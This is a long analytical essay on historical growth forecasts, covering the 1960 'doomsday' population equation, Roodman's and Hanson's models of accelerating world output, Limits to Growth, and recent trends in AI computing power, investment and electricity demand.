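In Kremer's fuller model, the feedback could end itself. Population can only grow so fast, so when technology improves quickly enough, population no longer keeps up and income per person rises. At low incomes, extra income means more surviving children. At high incomes, fertility falls, partly because parents' time becomes more valuable and education matters more. New ideas then raise incomes instead of population. This ends the feedback for population, but it leaves open what happens to economic output, to which researchers have fitted similar curves, and what would happen if AI could replace people as the source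 of ideas.

Kremer's model explains well why the break happened, but he wrote it three decades afterwards. He took the fall in fertility at high incomes from studies of what families had done, so the model does not show that anyone in 1960 could have calculated the date of the peak.

### Thirty years of apparent success

Demographers objected to the paper from the start, arguing that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes (The Week, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). In 1962 Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time.

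Dorn was wrong about that. The economist Javier Birchenall, in an October 2026 essay in *Science* that Nautilus quotes, writes that hyperbolic growth consistently did better than conventional projections, which kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which he lists in *Papers on World Population* as a follow-up to the original. The historian Alan MacEachern writes in SciTechDaily (2026) that population began to fall behind in about 1993, but Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994.

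The table above shows why the failure took so long to appear. In 1960 the real population was 8% above the curve and growing faster, so the gap reached 13% by 1970. During the 1970s the curve's growth rate overtook the real one, but the gap took about two decades to close. Someone who compared only the totals in 1985 would have concluded that the equation, if anything, predicted too few people, even though a comparison of growth rates would have shown by about 1980 that it had stopped working. Its success was therefore partly luck, because a starting value that was too low made up for growth that was too fast.

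Even a formal statistical test could miss the change. Kremer tested data up to 1990 for a break in the relationship at 1970. He found little evidence of one when he weighted the periods by their length, but he did find one without the weighting. Growth had also fallen below the trend before and recovered, as when the Black Death killed a third of Europe's people and the Mongol conquests reduced China's population from 115 million to 86 million. The slowdown after the 1960s was different because it came from rising incomes rather than war or disease.

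The 24 estimates used in 1960 could not have revealed this. They were population totals that ended in 1958, when the growth rate was still rising. The curve's close fit over two thousand years was evidence of how population had grown under past conditions, but not of whether families would keep having as many children. Separate figures for births and deaths would have been more useful. Spears says that population experts already understood in 1960 that falling mortality was driving the growth, which gave them good reason to expect the growth to end. They were right about that, but their population projections for the meantime were less accurate than the curve's.

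According to news.at, Birchenall says the mathematics was sound and the mistake was to treat temporary demographic changes as timeless laws. For example, he says, someone in 200 BC who extrapolated the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

### Refitting the curve

Yakovenko repeated the analysis with data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and concluded that no single hyperbola fits the whole period. At first, population grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. From around 3000 BC growth became super-exponential, but so slowly that the fitted curve would not have become infinite until 3130. Around 1700 the pace roughly quadrupled. The hyperbola that fits the next three centuries reaches its singularity in 2030, close to the original 2026.

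Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. In support, he cites his finding that carbon dioxide in the air rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. One would expect this if fossil fuels made the growth possible, but also if more people simply burned more fuel.

Kremer treats all of history as one process, and population growth did speed up long before 1700. It averaged 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and about twice that over the next sixteen centuries. But a single curve fits the early part badly. The 1960 formula gives 95 million people for the year 1, against 170 million in Kremer's table. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Elizabeth I to within 110. Yakovenko's curve for the period before 1700 misses that date by more than a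 thousand years. A singularity date can evidently shift a lot when the conditions behind the growth change.

After 2000 the data bend away from the hyperbola. Yakovenko describes the bend by adding a cutoff time τ to the formula:

N(t) = C / √((t_s − t)² + τ²)

Far from the singularity date t_s, this curve is almost the same as a hyperbola. Near t_s, the extra term keeps the denominator above zero, so the curve peaks where the singularity would have been. With τ at 32 years, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062.

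The world seems to have passed that maximum already, four years early. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly below those of the United Nations, so a total of 8.3 billion from another source isn't enough to show this. But the World Bank total was 8.06 billion in 2023, only 2% short of the maximum, and at the recent growth rate of about 0.9% a year it would have reached the maximum around the end of 2025. The formula also implies growth of only about 0.4% for 2026. Although it fitted more than three centuries of data well, its peak was too low within three years of the last data point.

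The date of the peak looks doubtful too. Yakovenko's formula assumes, rather than derives from the data, that the peak falls on the singularity date and that the decline mirrors the rise. The United Nations, which projects births and deaths instead of extending a curve, expected in 2024 that the population would peak in the mid-2080s. Nautilus gives the UN's projection for 2100 as around 10 billion. Yakovenko notes that the UN has been moving its expected peak earlier, and it may do so again. But a peak in 2030 would require population growth to fall from about 0.9% a year to zero in less than four years.

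Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, use an equation that can produce either kind of growth:

dN/dt = (N/τ) × e^(K × N)

τ is again a time constant, but with a different value. If K is positive, the growth rate rises with the population, which eventually goes to infinity. If K is negative, the growth rate falls as the population rises. They estimate that K changed from positive to negative around 1970, which agrees with the other evidence about when the feedback broke down.

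The catastrophes in the paper come from changing the equation. If the planet's capacity suddenly fell to 2 billion people, the population would halve by 2064. Zaccone told Gizmodo (*The Global Population Could Crash by 2064, New Model Suggests*) that this is an illustration, not a forecast. The 2 billion is an assumption, and the speed of the decline depends on a time constant fitted to growth since 1970, which there is no reason to expect a famine or nuclear winter to match. If runaway growth returned, the equation would give an infinite population in 2053 according to the preprint and around 2078 according to the journal version. Even the present, slower growth would lead to 74 billion people by 2260 if it continued, which Zaccone and Trachenko call unsustainable.

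### Did the warning defeat itself?

A forecast of disaster can fail because people act on it, and the world did roughly what Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended. According to MacEachern, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half of its 1960 level. (Population is still growing, partly because people also live longer, which lowers the birth rate needed to hold numbers steady.)

The paper reached a large audience. *Time* and *The New York Times* covered it, the comic strip *Pogo* made fun of it, and textbooks cited the equation into the 1980s. People also used its forecast in political arguments. A chemical industry witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 that the coming population explosion made pesticides necessary. In a 1971 abortion case before the US Supreme Court, the paper served as an argument that the government had no compelling reason to want more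 people. Neither example shows that the forecast changed how many children people had.

The timing is evidence against a large effect, because growth peaked within a few years of publication, too soon for a magazine story or a new tax to have changed family size around the world. Spears describes the fall in birth rates as a decades-long trend seen nearly everywhere. Popular Science lists women's education and employment, contraception and the move to cities among the causes, all of which spread for other reasons.

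Wider fears of overpopulation did affect policy, most harshly in India's forced sterilizations of 1975 to 1977 and China's one-child rule from 1979. But Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without coercion, and Cohen considers coercion counterproductive. If they are right, even the policies that most clearly grew out of these fears explain little of the fall in birth rates.

*Dr. Doom and the Housewife* describes a letter in von Foerster's papers from a pregnant woman in Nova Scotia, who wrote to him in November 1960 after reading about the forecast. She argued that overpopulation would soon cease to be a problem if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster agreed and promised to use what influence he had. MacEachern suggests that he may have been counting on this, and that the later fall in births proved him right. The letters are evidence of his sympathies,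 and wider access to birth control did help to reduce births. But crediting the warning itself would require evidence that it led to better access or smaller families somewhere than there would otherwise have been, and MacEachern does not identify any such place.

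## Does the long record of the world economy point to an explosion or a collapse?

World population stopped accelerating in the 1960s, but the world economy kept growing quickly. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, to about $74 trillion a year in 1990 dollars, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). If new ideas now raise incomes instead of the number of people, output could keep accelerating even though population does not. To see whether it has, researchers have estimated gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) back to the Stone Age.

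The early figures are mostly guesses about population. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by $400 each, a standard estimate of bare subsistence, to get $1.6 billion. The method is reasonable for a time when nearly everyone was poor, but it makes the output series only as reliable as the population estimates. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who compiled one of the most widely used series, introduces the longest-run numbers in *The Practice & Scope of Economic History* (2026) as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

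### A sequence of growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the last two million years as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. The paper fits this idea to the data in two ways. One adds several exponential curves together, so that the fastest eventually dominates. The other, which Hanson prefers, blends three curves with a formula that allows one mode to replace another either suddenly or gradually. These are the doubling times in the version of May 2000:

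| Mode | Three blended curves | Four added curves |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed | – | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

In the blended version, farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry grows about 140 times as fast as farming. If the next jump is similar in size, the economy will then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At two weeks per doubling, it would grow a thousandfold in about five months. Hanson makes the same inference in the final version of the paper, from December 2000, but writes that the evidence only "weakly suggests" it.

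The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks comes from the choice of model. The four added curves fit the data almost equally well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but the same reasoning then gives a doubling time of about three weeks to four years. The estimated date of the next transition ranges from 1963 to 2162, depending on the model and on which past mode the current one resembles.

Growth since 2000 also counts against the blended version, which puts the midpoint of the transition to industry in 2020. At that point the growth rate should be halfway between those of farming and industry, or about 5.5% a year, which would double the world economy every 12.5 years. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. The 6.3-year doubling time is therefore probably too short, and the two-week forecast is calculated from it.

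Hanson suggests that a faster mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. It could then grow for a long time inside the old economy before anyone noticed it in the totals. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the whole economy took roughly a century to double. Computer hardware, which doubled every one to two years when Hanson wrote, could be a similar early sign. But Hanson notes that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them, so one such sector is weak evidence that a new mode is coming.

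### One accelerating process

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, instead fits a single equation to the whole period from 10,000 BC to 2019. In simplified form it is

growth rate of output = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is world output, and s measures how much growth the economy gets from reinvesting it. δ is a constant rate of gain or loss, such as the rate at which knowledge and equipment disappear. The random shocks include plagues, wars and lucky inventions.

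The exponent B determines the shape of the curve. If B is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, as in the population equation of 1960. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%, so each doubling takes only about two-thirds as long as the one before. Without losses or shocks, the remaining time is

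years to the singularity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

The shocks have lasting effects, because a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. In 20 simulated histories that start from the output of 10,000 BC, one economy explodes by 3000 BC while others have not exploded by AD 5000. Over 10,000 simulations, actual history mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Starting from the output of 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, and the chance that no explosion ever happens is about 1 in 10^69.

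The 95% confidence range for the median year, 2047, is 16 years either way, assuming the equation is correct. Roodman also fitted the model to data going back a million years. The median was then 2041 with one observation per decade after 1950, and 2060 with annual observations.

### Why investment in technology makes growth accelerate

Roodman's equation is closer to standard economic theory than its infinite result might suggest. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* explains the acceleration with an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output per year. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, like building a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology doubles output again, because everyone can use a better method at once.

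In the first generation, the economy reinvests enough to raise every input from 1 to 2, so output rises to 2 × 2 = 4. With four times the output, it can reinvest four times as much. Every input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. The table continues the example for one more generation and compares it with an economy whose technology never improves.

| Generation | Each input, including technology | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
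|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

Output doubles each generation if technology stays the same, but grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold if technology improves. In the growth theory he developed in the 1950s, Robert Solow assumed that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, however much the economy invests in them, so his model predicts steady growth instead of an explosion.

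Growth can accelerate even if research gets harder. Roodman's technical paper includes a parameter for how the level of technology affects the yield of further investment in it. At −1, doubling the level of technology halves the yield. US data for 1930 to 2015 suggest a value of about −3, so each doubling cuts the yield to an eighth. In Roodman's example, the economy remains explosive at any value above −9.

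But that result depends on labour and skills growing along with output. Rising incomes now lead to smaller families, and the example assumes that investment in education exactly offsets this. If labour and skills stopped responding to output altogether, the same stability formula would allow an explosion only at values above about −0.4, so there would be none at −3. An explosion therefore depends heavily on whether the economy can still turn extra output into more workers, or into machines that do the same work. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

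### Too fast in the 19th century, too slow since 1990

To test the model's predictions, Roodman fitted it to the data before each date and compared the forecast for that date with the actual figure. World output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of what the model expected from earlier history. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the start of industrial growth. The four observations since 1990 were all low compared with the forecasts. If the equation were right, high and low results would be mixed at random, so these long runs mean it leaves out something that affects growth for decades at a time.

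Recent growth has been much slower than a smooth curve reaching infinity in 2047 would require. With an exponent of 0.55, output would have to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 and would have to double by about 2028. Actual growth averaged 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Starting from that rate, a curve with the same exponent reaches infinity in about 2069.

The predicted date has also moved later. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047, so the predicted explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. A simple hyperbola that Hanson fitted for comparison would have become infinite in 2004.

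AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar pattern in DeLong's data. The long-run relationship between the economy's size and its growth implies an exponent of 0.5 to 0.75, close to Roodman's, but 20th-century growth fell well below the trend, and in the last half-century growth slowed instead of accelerating.

Some recent research suggests that productivity doesn't even grow exponentially. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that, across countries and periods, total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) rises by roughly constant amounts, so its percentage growth rate falls. For the distant past, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) describes a series of straight lines with different slopes, which looks more like occasional breaks than continuous acceleration. Total output can still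 grow faster than productivity if labour and capital increase.

### Can the early data show steady acceleration?

Everyone in this debate agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, asks whether it had already been speeding up for thousands of years. If it had, acceleration looks like a general property of growing economies and is more likely to resume. Otherwise, the Industrial Revolution may have been a single change from slow to fast growth.

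Garfinkel found almost no evidence of earlier acceleration. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC, for example, seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Fitting an equation like Roodman's to population data that end in 1700 gave an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean ordinary exponential growth, and almost reaches Roodman's estimate for output, so the data before 1700 can't settle whether growth was accelerating.

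A moderate error in one population figure could produce the apparent acceleration. In Kremer's table, population growth roughly doubles after the year 1, from 0.037% to about 0.073% a year. If there were 255 million people in the year 1 instead of 170 million, the rates before and after would be 0.042% and just under 0.05%, and most of the acceleration would disappear. An error of that size is quite possible, since the historical database that Roodman uses to judge uncertainty gives a margin of 75% either way for that year.

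Roodman checked whether errors in the early data affect the result. Raising or lowering all the estimates according to their uncertainty, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, moved the predicted date of the explosion only to 2043 or 2050. The date therefore depends little on the level of ancient output. Because the test moved all the figures in the same direction, it could not show whether growth had accelerated steadily or in separate jumps.

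Garfinkel also gives historical reasons to prefer separate jumps. If growth depends mainly on the number of people who might have ideas, it is odd that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, when China had about thirty times as many people and similar technology. North and South Korea have grown at very different rates for reasons unrelated to their populations. Before fossil fuels, nearly all energy came from plants, which limited how much anyone could produce. Removing that limit could speed up growth once without starting an endless acceleration.

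In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the early data are probably too noisy to use, but argued that continuous acceleration is still the simpler theory. He said that three separate exponentials need more adjustable numbers and fit the relatively good data since 1500 badly. He also thinks growth tends to change after a certain number of doublings, not a certain number of years, so recent centuries should count for more. That is a good reason to give little weight to slow growth in antiquity, but it also gives more weight to the slowdown of recent decades, which is evidence against his theory.

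Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the exponent equals 1, when any exponent above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. But an exponent just above zero would make little difference this century. At 3.7% growth, the singularity is 27 years away with an exponent of 1, 50 years with 0.55, and about 270 years with 0.1. A forecast of an explosion within decades depends on the exponent being near Roodman's estimate and on growth returning to the curve, which it has not followed since 1990.

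The two were closer on what this means for the future. Roodman found separate accelerations quite plausible and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. Garfinkel pointed out that if growth has jumped twice, one natural estimate puts the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, but this estimate doesn't include a date. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, where Roodman worked, argues in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes that Hanson's modes also make an explosion this century plausible. But he concedes there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern. Two past jumps are good evidence that growth rates can change enormously, but they are too few to predict when the next change will come.

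### When explosion turns into implosion

An economy that can explode may also be able to collapse. Roodman simulated two economies that began with almost identical amounts of capital, skills and technology, 0.03117 units of each in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first grew slowly for a long time and then exploded around 1800, while the second decayed. Capital wears out and people forget skills, so an economy has to reinvest enough to replace its losses. An economy that invests slightly more than that grows and can then invest still more, while one that invests slightly less shrinks and falls further behind.

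This kind of collapse is a remote danger for the present world economy. In Roodman's fit to a million years of data, growth and decay balance at a world output of roughly $80 million a year, enough to keep about 190,000 people at subsistence. The earliest humans in the data were below that level, and in the model their economy had a 98% chance of never taking off. World output in 2019 was almost a million times the balance point.

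Roodman had to add natural resources to the model to make a large economy collapse. The resources renew by 0.1% a year, while production uses them up in proportion to output. The slow renewal helps at first, and the explosion begins about a thousand years earlier. Then output grows so fast that it exhausts the resources, and production falls to zero.

The fall is so sudden because output depends only weakly on resources until they are almost gone. In the model's equation, losing half the resources lowers output by about 7%, and losing 90% lowers it by about 21%. The simulation also assumes that each unit of output uses the same amount of resources over time, and that people don't change their behaviour as supplies run down. If resource use per unit of output fell as quickly as output rose, the amount used each year would stay constant.

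Roodman concludes that the human economy is inherently unstable and could either explode or collapse. An explosion requires output to keep increasing both technology and the labour or machines that use it. A collapse from today's level requires growth to destroy something essential faster than people can replace it or learn to do without it. The historical data that Roodman fitted don't include measurements of resources, so they are not evidence that growth will do this.

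### The Limits to Growth

Growth doesn't have to be super-exponential to end in collapse. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller, used World3, a computer model that links population, industry, food, services, pollution and non-renewable resources. It concluded that continued economic growth without regard for environmental costs would cause sharp declines in food, living standards and eventually population within the 21st century (Club of Rome, *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*, 2021).

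In World3, population and industrial capital grow faster the larger they get, while the limits on their growth take effect only after a delay. As resources become scarce, industry has to devote more of its capital to extracting them, which leaves less to replace worn-out machines. Pollution harms health and farming years after its release. Population and capital therefore grow past the level the environment can support, and then decline.

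The model produces different futures depending on what it assumes about resources, technology and social priorities. Resilience, a website about sustainability, describes four scenarios that researchers have compared with real data:

| Scenario | Main assumption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Past behaviour continues | Industry declines, then population |
| Business as usual 2 | The same, with more resources | Pollution causes a collapse |
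| Comprehensive technology | Very rapid technical progress | Industry declines, population levels off |
| Stabilized world | Technical progress and new social priorities | Industry and population level off |

In the first scenario, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. Graham Turner's comparisons, most recently in 2014, found that the world was following a path that ended in collapse. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, found that the second and third scenarios matched most closely. In both, growth stops within about a decade of the study, but only the second ends in collapse.

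The stabilized world scenario fit the data worst, but Herrington notes that the differences between scenarios were rarely big and sometimes insignificant. Scenarios with very different futures had almost the same past, just as S-curves with different ceilings look alike early on. The close match is evidence that World3 describes growth well up to now, but it is only weak evidence about whether collapse comes next.

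*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the model's parameters to fit newer data. The collapse still began within the coming decade, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later. The largest adjustments were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution takes effect and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry. The recalibration kept the model's structure, so the new result is not independent evidence that the structure is right.

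The date depends most on non-renewable resources and persistent pollution, but Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) point out in *Understanding Global Systems Today* that researchers can't easily check the model's figures for either against available data. The forecast will soon be testable, though, because if industrial output is still rising in the mid-2030s, both the original timetable and the recalibrated one will be wrong. Even in the first scenario, industrial output peaks about a decade before population, so an industrial decline would come well before any large loss of life.

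## Is computing power still growing exponentially, and what could stop it?

Computing power has grown much faster than the world economy for decades, so forecasts about AI often start from it. But "computing power" can mean several things that grow at different rates. Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip. Computation per dollar matters more to chip buyers, and computation per watt matters to whoever has to power the chips. The total computing power installed for AI also depends on how much companies spend, so it can grow quickly even when chips improve slowly.

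| Quantity | Earlier doubling time | Newest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1 year at first, later 1.5 to 2 years | 2.1 years (2016–2024) |
| Computation per dollar | 3 years (1910–1950), 1 year (around 2001) | 1.7 years (2023–2025) |
| Computation per watt | 1.6 years (1946–2009) | 2.4 years |
| Total installed for AI | 7 months (average since 2022) | 9 months (mid-2025 to mid-2026) |

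In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, speculated that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. Krauss and Starkman recount in *Universal Limits on Computation* that the estimate later became 18 months to two years. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lists 15.3 billion transistors for its P100 of 2016 and 208 billion for its Blackwell chips of 2024, which is a doubling every 2.1 years. Nvidia has stayed this close to Moore's law partly by putting more silicon into each product. A Blackwell chip is two pieces of silicon joined together, and if only one piece is counted, the doubling time is 2.9 years.

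Epoch AI measured computation per dollar by dividing the performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. After inflation, a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, which is a doubling about every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Progress was very uneven, at 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The rate looks steadier over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar also doubled about every 1.7 years between the two chips.

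Computation per watt improves more slowly than it used to. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, found that it doubled about every 1.6 years between 1946 and 2009. For recent AI supercomputers, Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a 2025 study by Pilz and colleagues that puts the improvement at 1.34 times a year, or a doubling about every 2.4 years.

The total computing power installed for AI has grown fastest. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, a summary of Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, puts its growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022. By early 2026 the world had the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing power.

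### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the exponential growth of computing power to speed up. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, calculated that computation per dollar had doubled every three years in the first half of the 20th century, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by the time of writing. His explanation was that each technology, or paradigm, follows an S-curve. As it nears its limit, engineers and investors look harder for a replacement, which starts a new S-curve. In a talk published by the online magazine Edge, Kurzweil describes the shrinking of transistors on integrated circuits as the fifth paradigm in computing. Earlier, engineers had shrunk vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, and transistors then replaced them.

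The idea that new methods take over from old ones has held up fairly well. Progress on a single piece of silicon has slowed, but computation per dollar keeps growing because designers have found other improvements, such as circuits specialized for AI arithmetic. The predicted acceleration has not continued, since a doubling time of 1.7 years is longer than the one year that Kurzweil gave for 2001. However, the two figures are for different machines, and Nvidia's high profit margins may explain some of the gap. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar, partly because Epoch AI prices it at Google's manufacturing cost.

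Critics object that a chain of S-curves only adds up to an exponential if each new technology arrives before the previous one runs out. Strong demand for a replacement doesn't guarantee that one exists, and five paradigms provide only four successful transitions as evidence. The physicist Seth Lloyd calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" (Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*). Growth can also level off even if new technologies keep arriving. If one technology allowed ten doublings, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, the total would never exceed twenty.

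The objection shows that growth could stop, but not when. Kurzweil has pointed out that early forecasters expected chips to stop shrinking in 2002. The sources of funding and supplies for the present growth are a better guide to the coming years.

### Slower sales growth, faster growth for agents

Quarterly sales of AI computing power now double about every nine months, but they used to grow faster. In 2023 they rose about sixfold, a doubling time of under five months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Nearly all of that growth came from higher spending. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $22.4 billion a year later, while performance per dollar hardly changed.

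Since then, better chips and higher spending have both contributed. If performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year and computing power sold grows by a factor of 2.5, spending must be growing by a factor of about 1.7. If spending stopped growing but chips kept improving at the same rate, sales of computing power would still double about every 20 months.

Growth at 2.5 times a year is slower than in 2023 but still exponential. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin. By contrast, the computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

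The capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, has grown faster than raw computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the chips sold up to mid-2026 with all those sold up to a year earlier. The chips' total capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their total peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

Both figures can be right because agents need more than fast arithmetic. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, describes the workload behind the estimate. For each request, a model keeps 262,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in memory and processes only about 1,000 new ones. The chip has to move a lot of stored data for each small step, so its performance depends heavily on the size and speed of its memory and on its links to other chips. On this workload,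 one GB300 can do the work of eight H200s, an older Nvidia chip, although its advantage in peak arithmetic is much smaller. The Blackwell family, which includes the GB300, supplies about 73% of the world's capacity for agents but only 50% of its peak computing power.

In an invented example, 64 new chips are added to 100 old ones, and each new chip has 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an old one and 5.6 times its capacity for agents. Total arithmetic speed rises to 2.6 times its original level, and total capacity for agents rises to about 4.6 times.

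The higher figure is an estimate of what the hardware could do. When Epoch AI checked it with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the calculated speed. A 4.6-fold rise is also unlikely to recur every year. The GB300 has eight times the capacity of the H200, which was an unusually large step, and the next chip, Rubin, should have about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If the capacity sold keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually slow towards that rate.

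### Money

Five companies pay for much of this growth. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made capital investments of $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Over the first nine months of the year, their investment equalled 2.3% of US gross domestic product (GDP), up from 1.33% in 2025. All except Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in, so they have to borrow or sell shares.

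Investors became less willing to pay in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). OpenAI raised $11 billion of the $30 billion it had hoped for in its latest funding round.

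Lower share prices make new capital more expensive but don't cancel existing chip orders, so any effect on sales would be delayed. Demand was still growing in October, when the AI industry's revenue reached a yearly rate of $345 billion, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier. Revenue was growing faster than investment, which is a reason to doubt that funding will soon run out. But railways, electrification and the early internet all went through crashes and still changed the world, as Satariano and colleagues point out.

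Even without a crash, spending can't outgrow the economy forever. The time left before it reaches a given share of GDP is

years = ln(maximum share / present share) / ln(growth factor of spending / growth factor of GDP)

Suppose the US economy grows by 2% a year after inflation and the five companies' share starts at 2.3%. The middle column uses the 68% growth in spending implied by chip sales figures.

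| Share of US GDP | Spending grows 30% a year | 68% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 10% | 6.1 years | 2.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 18% | 8.5 years | 4.1 years | 3.1 years |

All private investment in the United States, including houses, factories and offices, comes to about 18% of GDP. At 68% growth, AI spending would reach that amount by about 2030. Spending growth will therefore probably have to slow within three or four years, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Some of the money goes abroad and other companies also invest, but these factors shift the dates only by months.

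Analysts already expect investment to grow more slowly. They forecast that the five companies will invest well over $1 trillion in 2027, but even $1.2 trillion would be only 30% above the annualized rate for the third quarter of 2026.

A spending limit would delay reaching a threshold but might not prevent it. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will rise a thousandfold in 7.5 years. If spending instead grows 68% a year until it reaches 10% of GDP, and then only as fast as the economy, sales would rise about fifteenfold in the first three years and then double every 20 months. The thousandfold rise would then take 13 years.

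### Electricity and construction

AI data centers drew about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State, according to Business Today. The chips used 11.8 gigawatts of this, and the rest went to cooling, networking and other equipment.

If installed computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and computation per watt only 1.34-fold, electricity use nearly doubles every year. Epoch AI found the same yearly doubling in the power needs of leading AI supercomputers, and calculated that the largest one would need 9 gigawatts in 2030 if the trend continued. At that rate, all AI data centers combined would use about 420 gigawatts at the end of 2029 and more than 800 a year later. The United States now uses about 490 gigawatts of electricity on average, and the world about 3,500. Unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has so far, the growth of computing power will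 have to slow by about 2030.

A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. At the present growth rate, quarterly chip sales rise almost sevenfold in that time, so companies must choose sites and order equipment for a market several times larger than today's.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At the same pace, the largest would have the equivalent of about 6 million by January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion is expected to have only 3.7 million by then. Unless somebody builds a larger site, this trend is about to slow.

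Local opposition could slow it further. Many winners of the November 2026 US elections had campaigned against data centers, and Understanding AI expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to make AI regulation a priority.

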